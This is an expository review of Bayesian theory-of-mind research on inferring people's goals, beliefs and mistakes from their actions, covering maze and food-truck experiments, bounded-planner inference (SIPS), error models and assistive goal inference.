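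*Bayesian theory of mind* treats mind-reading as probabilistic inverse planning. On this account, people have a rough model of how goals and beliefs produce actions, and they use it to work backwards from the actions they see to the likely goals and beliefs. A typical test uses short animations of an agent moving around a map. Participants rate how likely each goal or belief is, and a program computes the probability of each from the same movements. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the average ratings and the program's output. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

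### Goals in simple mazes

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) begin *Action understanding as inverse planning* with the example of a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs the other way. They model three possible explanations: she is behaving erratically, she has changed her mind, or she has posted a letter and set off on her next errand.

The agents were dots in a maze, and the researchers told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. Each maze had three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. Sixteen participants watched a dot move, and when the animation paused they rated how likely each goal was. The models applied Bayes' rule to the same moves, using a planner with Boltzmann noise that favoured short routes. The planner was given the whole maze, so these agents could not have false beliefs.

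The models differed in the goals they allowed. One assumed a single fixed goal and could explain detours only as noise. A second allowed the goal to change along the way, and a third allowed one stop before the final goal. Baker and colleagues also tested a shortcut that used only the latest move and assumed that the agent wanted whatever it had just moved towards.

The shortcut misses the evidence that a gap in the wall provides. Suppose a dot walks round the end of the wall and reaches a point from which A and B are equally plausible goals. If the wall is solid, the dot had to go round in either case, so its route is little evidence of which one it wants. But if there is a gap leading towards B, a dot that wanted B would probably have used it. With the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B at this point, while the shortcut made them about equally likely.

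In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the agent had wanted at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 people saw an agent make one or more journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table shows how well each model's output correlated with participants' judgements on animations that were not used to set the model's parameters.

| Assumption about the goal | Judged during the path | Judged in hindsight | Predicting a new path |
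|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No single model did best throughout. People readily inferred that an agent had changed its mind when they looked back over a single path. When they saw several paths from different starting points bend through the same empty square, they concluded that the agent meant to go there.

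Treating every detour as noise, as the fixed-goal model does, also weakens the evidence an observer gets from the direct parts of a route. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β at 0.5, compared with 2 for the model with changing goals. At β = 2, an agent choosing between two moves takes the one that saves a step about seven times as often as the one that doesn't. At β = 0.5 the ratio is only 1.6, so each move is weak evidence about the goal.

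### A walk to a food truck that isn't there

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) modelled how people infer beliefs as well as goals, extending a model from *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011). In their scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

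People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he set out expecting to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears on the screen, so no path leads to it, and a model that identified goals only as objects at the end of efficient paths could not infer that he wanted it.

To draw this conclusion, an observer has to consider goals and beliefs together. For an observer who can see the whole scene, the posterior is

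P(g, b₀…b_T | a₁…a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) × P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here g is the student's goal, in this case how much he likes each truck. His belief before he moves is b₀, his action at step t is aₜ, and what he can see after it is oₜ. The sign ∏ means multiplying the terms for every step. The first two terms are the prior. P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) is the planner with its error model, and it uses the student's beliefs, whether or not they are true. The last term updates his belief when he sees something new. If the observer cannot see the whole scene, the calculation must also sum over the possible states of the world, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does.

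A calculation with invented numbers shows how an observer can infer the student's mistake from his detour. Suppose the student values his favourite truck at 2, his second choice at 1 and his last at 0. Walking to the far spot subtracts 0.5, and walking back subtracts another 0.5. He starts out certain of one of three things about the far spot, that it holds the Lebanese truck, that it holds the Mexican truck or that it is empty, and he corrects any mistake when he looks. The observer begins by treating all six rankings of the trucks as equally likely, and likewise all three beliefs, and assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 3.

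| What the observer has seen | Mexican is the favourite | Lebanese is the favourite | Korean is the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| He walks past the Korean truck | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| He sees the Lebanese truck and turns back | 74% | 1% | 25% |
| The same path, if the observer assumes he knew what was there | 33% | 7% | 60% |

Walking past the Korean truck suggests that he prefers another food, but doesn't show which one. Turning back almost completely rules out Lebanese as his favourite. It also raises the probability that he had expected to find the Mexican truck from a third to 74%, because that expectation and a preference for Mexican food explain the walk only together. The probability that he likes Korean best rises back to 25%, because someone who preferred Korean and wandered off by chance would also go back.

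In the last row, the observer assumes that the student knew all along that the Lebanese truck was there. The student then had no good reason to walk round the building and return, however he ranked the trucks, so the observer has to treat the walk as an error. The observer concludes that the student probably likes Korean food best, since that is what he ate, and learns nothing about how much he likes Mexican food.

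Baker and colleagues built this second kind of observer as one of three alternatives to the full model. Another assumed that the agent did not mind how far it walked, so a detour was hardly evidence of anything. The third related ratings directly to the agent's movement towards or away from each truck. Sixteen people rated the agent's preferences and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people knew an agent's preferences among three food carts and had to infer the carts' positions from its path.

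| Model | Preferences | Initial beliefs | Positions of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent already knows what is where | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at predicting preference ratings, as the calculation above would suggest. The cart task gives some of the strongest evidence for the full model. In one scenario, the agent looks north, walks west and then returns north. Participants inferred that its favourite was in the west and its second choice in the north. The favourite must have been closed, since the agent did not eat there. The researchers had not designed the model for this task, but it still matched people's answers closely.

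The 0.91 for preferences shows only that the model gets about seven broad judgements right. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning, and within a type the model's predictions had no detectable relation to people's ratings of preferences. Ratings of beliefs also varied with small changes in the layout, and the model captured some of that variation.

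### A closed noodle shop and a tempting doughnut

Baker and colleagues wanted to explain human judgement, whereas Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wanted software to learn what people value from their choices, and used human judgement to check their method. They worried about recurring errors. An observer who treats errors as random noise will conclude that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit wants to go on smoking.

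Their agents can be wrong about the world and inconsistent over time. The inconsistency comes from *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a higher k means a more impatient agent. Suppose k is 1, a vegetarian café is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 6. When the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café is six, the doughnut counts for 1.2 and the café for 1.4, so the agent sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and the café, two steps further on, for only 3.3, so the agent now prefers the doughnut.

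A *naive* agent does not foresee this change of heart, so it walks the short way past the doughnuts and gives in, while a *sophisticated* agent foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

In one scenario, a man takes the longer route. It leads past a noodle shop, which is closed, and he ends up eating at the café. An observer can work out what he wanted in three steps:

1. *List the possible agents.* Each is a combination of beliefs about which places are open, values for each kind of food, a type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), a degree of impatience and a level of noise.
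2. *Ask how likely each agent is to take this path.* A man who loves noodles and thinks the shop is open will walk to it, find it closed and carry on to the café. A sophisticated man who prefers the café but finds doughnuts hard to resist will also go this way. A consistent man who simply prefers the café will take the short route, unless he makes an unlikely error.
3. *Multiply by the prior and compare.* The value of noodles and the belief about the shop now depend on each other. If the man thought it was open, the path suggests that he likes noodles. If he knew it was closed, his liking for noodles could not have affected his route, so the path says nothing about it.

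An observer who ignores the possibility of a false belief must assume that the man knew the noodle shop was closed. They conclude that he wanted the café and that he took the longer route because of a weakness for doughnuts or carelessness. If he actually wanted noodles, they are wrong about his favourite food and may also be wrong that doughnuts tempt him. Software that learned his preferences this way would keep recommending the café after the noodle shop reopened.

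Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this path in their own words. One wrote that the man had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. Another 31 people explained a path on which the agent passes one branch of the doughnut chain and eats at another. For each path, people and the model agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation, and favoured false beliefs and preferences over temptation. The model rated temptation lower because it requires a coincidence. The café has to be attractive enough for the agent to set out for it, but not attractive enough for him to resist the doughnuts on the way. A separate group of 120 people, who knew that the agent had accurate information and had already seen him choose the café twice, rated temptation highest.

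The last experiment tested whether people infer preferences simply by counting choices. Fifty participants saw an agent make three trips, two ending with doughnuts and one at the café. Counting would suggest that the agent preferred doughnuts, but 54% of participants said that the agent preferred the café, and the model gave that preference a probability of 59%.

The similarity of the two figures is weaker support than it seems. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 points either way, which includes an even split, and if each person gave one answer, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points. Also, the 59% is how confident one observer should be, while the 54% is a share of people. If all fifty people had reasoned exactly like the model and given the likelier answer, all fifty would have chosen the café. The result does show that many people consider more than the count.

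### Calculation or shortcut

A good fit does not show that anyone carries out these calculations. In the first maze experiment, the shortcut that used only the latest move fit people's judgements almost as well as the best model did (0.96 against 0.97). Nearly all of the difference came from a few positions like the one beside the gap. When an agent walks straight to something, every method gives the same answer, and much everyday behaviour may be this direct.

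The movement shortcut in the food-truck experiment also predicted beliefs as well as the full model. But it needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, and its predictions for the first fell mostly into two clusters, while people's ratings were more graded. A rule that needs refitting for each task is a poor explanation of how people handle new tasks. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* examined cases with no movement to watch, such as inferring from an open door that somebody left in a hurry. A model that reconstructed the person's actions fitted people's judgements better than one that relied on simple cues.

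These results are evidence against the specific shortcuts researchers have tested, but they do not establish that people weigh every combination of belief and desire. Baker and colleagues do not claim this, and they suggest that an observer of the food trucks could start with no view about the student's beliefs, work out his preferences from the whole path, and then go back and infer what he must have expected. Someone who did this might give almost the same ratings. Averaging the ratings further obscures how people reason, because a group split between people sure of one goal and people sure of another can produce the same middling average as a group in which everyone is unsure.

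People may also choose when to infer others' goals. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) used games in which participants lost one point for watching someone else and three for moving, so working out another player's goal was worthwhile only if it saved more points than watching used up. Its model used the same preset parameters in all four experiments, which removes the concern that researchers tune such models to the ratings they are trying to explain. The model still considered every pairing of goal and belief, which is practical only when there are few pairings.

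In all these tasks, the researchers also supply or tightly limit the list of possible goals. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, argues that theory of mind can only search among goals the observer already knows. Someone who had never heard of a postal service could watch a person put a letter in a box and never work out why, however well they reasoned. The paper offers no data, but the point applies to any observer, human or machine, who works from a fixed list.

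### Agreeing with people and being right

The more serious weakness is that Baker and colleagues and Evans and colleagues both tested their models against other people's ratings. The agents were figures on a screen following paths that the researchers had laid out, so nobody could ask the student which truck he had hoped for. A high correlation shows that the model reaches the same conclusions as people. If people systematically misjudge one another, a model that matches them perfectly will make the same mistakes.

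Baker and colleagues think observers could overestimate how well other people plan. People may plan well when they face an old and familiar problem, such as walking to lunch, and observers may be right to expect this. But observers could also expect good planning in choices about money or risk, where people plan much less well. The researchers suggest that this is why experiments showing irrational choices are so surprising. A machine trained to copy human judgements would make the same mistake.

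The experiments also tested only some kinds of error. The food-truck design produced 78 scenarios, but the researchers left out five because no rational agent would have behaved that way. This removed the most baffling paths but kept false beliefs, since a person can act rationally on a false belief. In the mazes, the best model's fitted β ranged from 0.5 to 5 across experiments. This value describes how much noise the observers seemed to expect from a dot, not how often people err.

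Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at reading preferences in simple, familiar settings, which is reasonable for choices such as what to have for lunch. They also say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for the field. For instance, observers could easily disagree about what the smoker in their example really wants, and polling more people would not settle it. One way to get an independent answer is to give a simulated agent a goal before it acts. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* and paid participants for identifying the true goal. Participants could recognise the goal behind a badly planned path that misled a model which treated mistakes only as noise.

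## Simulated agents and observers: goals behind failed plans

Researchers choose both a simulated agent's goal and how it makes mistakes. Most research on goal inference has used agents whose mistakes come from random noise, which describes some kinds of mistakes much better than others.

Suppose an agent in a maze wants a gem behind a locked door. It walks ten steps to the door without the key, walks back to fetch it, and returns to the door. The agent made one mistake, failing to plan for the key, and each step towards the door followed sensibly from it. A Boltzmann observer has to treat these steps as ten separate errors. Every step away from the key adds two moves, one out and one back. If each move has a reward of −1, an agent with β = 1 takes such a step about 14% as often as a step towards the key, and ten in a row are about two billionths as likely as ten steps towards the key. The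 observer will therefore favour any other goal that makes the walk less surprising. Lowering β makes long detours less improbable but, as in Baker and colleagues' mazes, weakens the evidence from every other move.

Irreversible mistakes are harder still. An agent that uses its only key on the wrong door may lose the gem for good. Boltzmann errors are less likely the further they set the agent back, so this observer assigns the lowest probability to errors that ruin a plan completely.

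In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) moved the randomness from the agent's actions to its planning. They wanted machines to do what toddlers apparently do when they help an adult whose plan has failed. Their agent is a *bounded planner*, which can search only a limited distance or for a limited time before acting.

### An agent that plans part of the way

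The agent repeats four steps until it reaches its goal or gets stuck:

1. *Draw a search budget.* The *search budget* is the amount of planning the agent does before it acts, counted as the number of situations it examines. The agent draws a new budget at random each time it plans. With the settings in most of the tests, the average is 38, about one budget in ten is below 10, and about one in 28 is 100 or more.
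2. *Search towards the goal.* The agent examines situations it could reach from where it is. It scores each one by adding the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the distance still to go, and usually examines the one with the lowest total next. The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard method for finding routes.
3. *Carry out the partial plan.* When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last situation it selected, even if that is well short of the goal.
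4. *Plan again.* At the end of the partial plan, or if something unexpected happens, the agent draws a new budget and searches from its new position.

The rough estimate in the second step helps the agent search efficiently, but can also mislead it. In a maze, this estimate might be the distance to the gem, ignoring locked doors. A square next to the gem then looks promising even if the agent has no key. An agent with a large search budget discovers the problem during the search, but one with a small budget discovers it only after walking to the door, or uses up a key that it needed elsewhere.

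The formula for choosing the next situation s to examine resembles the Boltzmann formula for actions:

P(examine s) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + estimated cost to go) / γ)

A higher γ makes the agent's search for a plan more erratic. But the agent follows the resulting plan exactly, so a single unlucky search can produce a long, orderly walk in the wrong direction.

### An observer that tracks several explanations

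To infer the goal exactly, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of every plan the agent might have formed at every moment, and there are far too many plans to do this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), instead keeps a limited collection of hypotheses, each with a goal, a plan for reaching it and a weight. The accuracy tests used between 30 and 200 hypotheses at a time.

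Each time the agent moves, the program goes through its collection of hypotheses. If a hypothesis's plan has run out, the program first extends it by drawing a budget and searching, as the agent would. Most hypotheses already include a next step and need no new search, which saves a lot of computing.

The program then reweights each hypothesis according to how well it predicted what the agent did. It allows for slightly inaccurate observations, but a hypothesis that places the agent one square from its actual position still has its weight cut by a factor of about 3,000. When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the program resamples by drawing a new collection at random from the old one, in proportion to the weights. Good hypotheses get several copies, and most poor ones disappear.

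An invented case shows how this works when the goal becomes unreachable. An agent stands at a crossroads with one key, which opens any door but works only once. A yellow gem lies in the open, a red gem is behind one door, and a blue gem is behind two successive doors. A locked storeroom contains two more keys. An agent that wants the blue gem should open the storeroom first, but this one uses its key on the first door to the blue gem and gets stuck at the second. It can no longer get the blue gem or the red one.

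Suppose the observer starts with twelve hypotheses, four for each gem, each with a weight of 1. Two of the four blue hypotheses have budgets large enough to find the plan that goes through the storeroom. The other two are short-sighted and predict that the agent will head straight for the blue gem. The red and yellow hypotheses predict that it will head for the red and yellow gems. When the agent opens the first blue door, the two short-sighted blue hypotheses keep their weight of 1 because they predicted this. The other ten predicted something else, and in this example their weights fall to 0.01. The blue gem now has 2.02 of the total weight of 2.10, or 96%. If the program resamples, about eleven of the twelve new hypotheses will be copies of the short-sighted blue ones.

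For comparison, a Boltzmann observer might assume that the gem an agent wants is worth 10, that a detour subtracts 2, and that β is 1.

| Observer, after the agent opens the first blue door | Blue | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes no errors | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Boltzmann noise | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Bounded planner | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The first observer assumes that the agent never errs. Such an agent would not open the blue door whichever gem it wanted, so this observer cannot explain the action. The Boltzmann observer chooses yellow because opening the door would only briefly delay an agent that wanted the yellow gem, but would prevent an agent that wanted either of the other gems from getting it. This is like concluding that a chess player who blunders wants to lose. The third observer can infer that the agent wants the blue gem because its hypotheses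 only have to explain how the agent got to where it is, and a plan that never reaches the goal can still explain that.

With only twelve hypotheses, the result depends partly on luck. If large and small budgets are equally likely, all four blue hypotheses will have large ones one time in sixteen. None of the twelve would then predict the agent's move, and the observer would again give each gem a probability of one third. SIPS can reduce this risk by *rejuvenating* hypotheses. It may give a hypothesis a new goal near the agent's current position, or replan from the point where the predicted and actual paths diverged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed rejuvenation for their failed-plan examples, but left it out of the accuracy tests because it takes longer and is hard to tune.

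### Accuracy and running time

The researchers tested SIPS in four settings. In Taxi, a cab takes a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent looks for one of three gems in a maze with about 100,000 possible situations. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker chooses among twenty sets of attacks on up to ten servers, and there are about 10³⁰ possible situations.

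The main comparison was with Bayesian IRL, which computes in advance how good each action is in every situation for each goal, adds Boltzmann noise and applies Bayes' rule. The larger settings have too many situations to compute them all, so the program used a sample. A second version was given in advance the situations the agents would visit. No real observer could have this information, but this version shows how well the noise model does when computing time is less of an obstacle. The researchers also tested a plan-recognition method, which finds the shortest way to complete each goal from the agent's current position and makes a goal exponentially less likely the longer the detour it implies.

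The table gives results for imperfectly planned paths. The percentages show how often each method ranked the true goal highest three-quarters of the way along the path, and the times are averages per step.

| Setting | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with foreknowledge | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 79%, 0.2 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 75%, 6.3 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
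| Block Words | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 93%, 2.1 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 100%, 330 s |

SIPS easily beat ordinary Bayesian IRL in three of the four settings, but this is weak evidence for its error model. Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in the gem maze and Intrusion Detection because its calculation never settled on useful values. In Taxi, where the calculation finished, ordinary Bayesian IRL was more accurate than SIPS. The version of Bayesian IRL with foreknowledge was about as accurate as SIPS overall. Plan recognition scored best in every setting but took roughly three to twelve times as long as SIPS. Running times for SIPS and Bayesian IRL are only roughly comparable because the programs used different languages and ran on different computers.

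A bounded observer can still be more useful to an assistant deciding when it is sure enough to help. Halfway through the imperfect paths in Block Words, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 89%, compared with 77% for plan recognition and 29% for Bayesian IRL with foreknowledge. Modeling the randomness as part of planning makes each move stronger evidence, because an agent with a plan sticks to it.

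The table also reveals little about failure, because most of the settings don't allow irreversible mistakes. To test such mistakes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues presented two paths through the gem maze on which the agent wasted its only key trying to reach the blue gem. SIPS inferred that the blue gem was the goal both times, and on one path it did so when the agent ignored two keys it would need and turned towards the first blue door. Bayesian IRL favoured the red gem on both paths. Plan recognition, which assumes that the agent can always still reach its goal, rated the three gems equally likely after one failure. After the other, it inferred that the goal was the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still get.

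Two examples show that the method can recover a goal from a failed plan, but not how often it does. The researchers ran a pilot study in which people rated how likely each goal was on ten paths, six of them badly planned or failed. SIPS's output correlated with the average ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with foreknowledge. On one path where the agent turned back for a second key, the Boltzmann observer kept favouring the wrong gem, because it assumes random noise, which makes an agent quite likely to undo its last few steps. The pilot had only eight participants according to the main text, and five according to the supplement.

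### Confused goals and slips

A bounded planner fails only by planning too little. Alanqary and colleagues added two more kinds of mistake to the agent and compared the resulting observers with a larger group of people. At each step, the agent's goal has a small chance of changing into a similar one, so an agent spelling "pear" may start to build "paer" and correct it later. The agent may also slip, taking a random action instead of the next one in its plan. Unlike Boltzmann errors, these slips are equally likely whether they are harmless or disastrous.

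One clue to the kind of error is how long it lasts. Someone who leaves the house without their keys may have just slipped up if they turn back immediately, but probably did not think ahead if they only turn back at the bus stop. Alanqary and colleagues used this idea to design 16 paths through the gem maze and 16 sequences of block stacking, some with no mistakes and others each showing a particular kind of mistake. They recruited 20 people for the maze and analysed the answers of 18, and recruited 32 for the blocks and analysed the answers of 27. They excluded the rest for failing comprehension checks or scoring too few points.

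The full observer allowed for every kind of mistake in the setting. The maze had no confused goals, because a gem is too simple a goal to confuse. The researchers compared the full observer with versions that each left out one kind of mistake, and with a Boltzmann observer. The full observer's output correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words, higher than any alternative.

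In one maze, the agent used a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting two other keys, and got stuck at the second door. People and the full observer identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened. The Boltzmann observer's probability for red fell then and its probability for yellow rose, since the agent could reach the yellow gem without a key. When the agent spelled "paer", people and the full observer inferred "pear". The Boltzmann observer gave a higher probability to "reap", which would take fewer moves to build from the blocks as they stood.

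The full observer's advantage depended on the kind of mistake. In the maze, it matched people best when the agent had planned badly, but observers that allowed only for noise did slightly better when the agent had slipped. In Block Words, the full observer was best on misspellings, but some of the simpler observers slightly outperformed it on slips and poor plans. Random noise can imitate a short mistake but not a long one, which is apparently why even the Boltzmann observer did well on the poor plans, since the agent needed only one or two actions to correct them.

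The Boltzmann observer could fit judgements in the maze only by treating the agent as almost random. Its best setting was 0.125, the lowest the researchers tried. At this setting, an agent steps towards its goal only about 1.3 times as often as it steps directly away from it.

Some participants also said whether they had noticed a mistake. Nobody reported one when there was none, and people detected 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in Block Words. However, they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues concluded that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the error. This is plausible, but it also means that the model's match with people's goal judgements does not show that people sort errors as the model does. Someone could guess "pear" from the letters in the tower without deciding whether the agent had misspelled the word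 or dropped a block in the wrong place.

### Goals that nobody has listed

All these observers worked from a list of at most twenty goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list from Block Words. They told 100 participants that the agent might be spelling any English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities depending on the blocks.

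Their program suggests goals by completing partial words, then uses inverse planning to discard suggestions that don't fit the agent's actions. For instance, when the agent puts "i" on "nk", the program suggests "pink". If the agent then puts "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to move the "t" again to get to the "p". A program that only completed partial words would keep suggesting "pink".

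The researchers measured how far each method's guesses overlapped with people's, where 1 means complete agreement. The combined program scored 0.35, exact inference over every word scored 0.31, and completing words without inverse planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped at only 0.44, which left little room for improvement. The program did best when it kept only two hypotheses at a time, though it could then get stuck on a misleading first guess, as people do. These results are one answer to the objection that an observer can only choose among goals it already knows, although the program still needs a dictionary.

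The same experiment casts some doubt on the idea that people imagine other people's short-sighted searches. The exact version of the model matched people better when the agent had a larger search budget. It also did slightly better with a simple search that spreads out evenly than with one guided towards the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may not model the details of another person's search when there are many possible goals. But few of the scenarios depended on a serious planning failure, so people might still model those details when someone locks a gem out of reach.

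### Unclear instructions

People who need help often say so, but their words may be as unreliable as their actions. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that interprets a person's words and actions together. If someone asks for "the red key" and there are three, the assistant considers which gem the person seems to be heading for and which red key would help them get it. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to make that request under each possible plan. In the gem maze and a simulated household, this assistant was more accurate and more helpful than one that followed instructions literally, one that only watched actions, and the general-purpose model GPT-4V.

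If an assistant of this kind treats its own behaviour as part of the human's plan, it will take its own inaction so far as evidence that the human doesn't need help. An outside observer doesn't face this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prevented it by having the assistant update its estimate of the goal using only the human's words and actions.

*SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies inverse planning to speech that is hard to hear. A robot that cannot tell whether a cook said "tomato" or "potato" can choose "tomato" if the cook is making a salad. The program first tries to turn the words into a task. It infers the person's goal from their actions only if the result is improbable, and then uses that goal to work out which request would have made sense.

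The researchers recorded 280 instructions and produced 3,080 sound files from them, adding background noise, accents and mispronunciations to most. The program chose the right task 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative and 80% for people. Using the actions alone gave 44%, and relying on the speech recogniser gave 64%. A mispronounced word is similar to a slip because the speaker knew what they wanted to say. The surrounding plan can reveal what they meant, but the experiment did not test cases where the plan itself was wrong.

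### Work from 2025 and 2026

Search budgets have not become standard in more recent work on goal inference. *AutoToM* (2025) automatically builds a Bayesian model suited to each question about a person's mind and assumes that the person acts rationally under that model. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* models an agent's choices with Boltzmann noise around the cost of the best plan from where the agent believes it is. Such models can attribute a failure to a false belief. But when a person knows everything relevant and fails because they don't think far enough ahead, the models have to attribute the failure to noise or some other cause. The assistants described above compromise by modeling an agent that estimates the cost of each action with a limited search, then chooses an action with Boltzmann noise.

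In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to infer goals quickly, using no records of what people really wanted. During training, the model is given some actions and proposes several possible goals, with a probability for each. A planner or another language model then calculates how likely those actions would be under each goal. The training rewards the model for proposing goals that explain the actions well, with a bonus for not becoming certain too soon. In the household tasks, it also rewards goals that seem sensible. After training, the model can propose goals without the slow calculation.

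A helper using the trained models sped up a simulated partner's task by 23% to 25% in a grid world. In household tasks, the speedup was 19.1% with the best trained model and 17.7% with the general-purpose model Gemini-3-Flash. The household speedup fell to 10.3% when the researchers trained the model to give only one goal instead of several hypotheses, and to 5.2% without the bonus for uncertainty.

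How the method handles mistakes depends on the planner or model that calculates the likelihood of actions during training. If it assigns a near-zero probability to a failed plan by someone who wants the blue gem, training will push the model being trained away from the right answer. The main results measure how much faster people finish their tasks and do not report failed plans separately, so readers cannot tell from them how serious this problem is.

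### Agents made to fit the observer

In the 2020 accuracy tests, SIPS, the bounded observer, had the correct error model from the start. The imperfect paths came from the same kind of planner that it assumed, with the same average budget, search noise and rough estimate of distance. Given this advantage, its 70% accuracy in the gem maze looks modest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on agents that did not match its assumptions. In the gem maze, it ranked the true goal first for 58% of paths by Boltzmann agents and 80% of optimal paths, compared with 73% of paths by the kind of agent it assumes. In Block Words, the figure fell to 43% for agents that judged progress only by counting the unfinished parts of the word. It was even lower, at 37%, when SIPS used the same crude estimate as those agents. Much of the difficulty therefore arose because the agents behaved too erratically to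 reveal their goals, and a better error model would not have helped.

The most relevant test used paths from five people rather than from agents programmed to plan like the model. SIPS identified the right goal 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in Block Words. However, the experiment apparently recorded a person's moves only if they achieved the goal, and participants could abandon a task that had become impossible. If so, the human paths include detours but no failures, even though the method was developed mainly to handle failed plans.

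Alanqary and colleagues used paths that did fail, but they designed them to illustrate the kinds of mistakes their model describes. They counted participants as right for naming the goal the designers had in mind, and they chose failures whose cause was fairly easy to see. Real failures may be less clear. Researchers have since estimated search budgets from human chess games, where the players' mistakes are their own. The *MindZero* system also helped twelve people with household tasks in a simulator, making them 19.7% faster on average. Gemini-3-Flash made them 23.4% faster, which was not reliably different. The people chose their own actions, but the researchers assigned their goals and tested whether help saved time, so the experiment does not show how well the system interprets a failed plan.

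The simulated agents in the maze and block studies also know exactly how their world works. In the crossroads example, a person who believed that a key could open any number of doors might plan at length and still open the first blue door. SIPS would correctly infer that they wanted the blue gem, but it would wrongly attribute their mistake to not planning far enough ahead. An assistant relying on that inference might give them more time to plan, when they needed to know that the key works only once.

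## User studies: learning a person's mistaken model of the world

An assistant helping someone who wrongly believes that a key can open any number of doors has to work out what they believe about keys. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a method for learning such beliefs from people's actions. They reasoned that an action that looks wrong may be right, or nearly right, for the world as the person believes it to be. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have braked correctly for a dry one.

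The *real dynamics* are the rules that determine what each action does. The *internal dynamics* are what the person thinks those rules are, and they make up the person's *internal model*. The student looking for the Mexican food truck was wrong about where something was, whereas the skidding driver is wrong about what braking will do. Such errors can be widespread. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic study in which people's judgements about how thrown objects move were closer to an Aristotelian theory of motion than to Newton's. People tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

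### Reversed controls

Suppose a device has two buttons and a target on either side, and a wiring fault has reversed the buttons. A person who wants the left target and doesn't know about the fault presses the left button, and the device moves right. An observer who knows about the fault sees this. The observer started with even odds on the two targets and assumes Boltzmann noise in the person's choices, with β = 3. The observer's inference about the intended target depends on what they think the person believes about the buttons.

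| What the observer assumes about the person | Wants the left target | Wants the right target |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the buttons are reversed | 5% | 95% |
| Thinks that the buttons are normal | 95% | 5% |
| Equally likely to believe either | 50% | 50% |

An observer who assumes that the person understands the device gets the goal wrong. If the observer is unsure what the person believes, they learn nothing about the goal, because two explanations fit the press equally well: the person wants the left target and thinks the buttons are normal, or wants the right target and knows about the fault. More presses would not help if the person's beliefs stayed the same, since both explanations predict the same presses. This is a simple case of a general limit on what an observer can learn from behaviour about beliefs and preferences.

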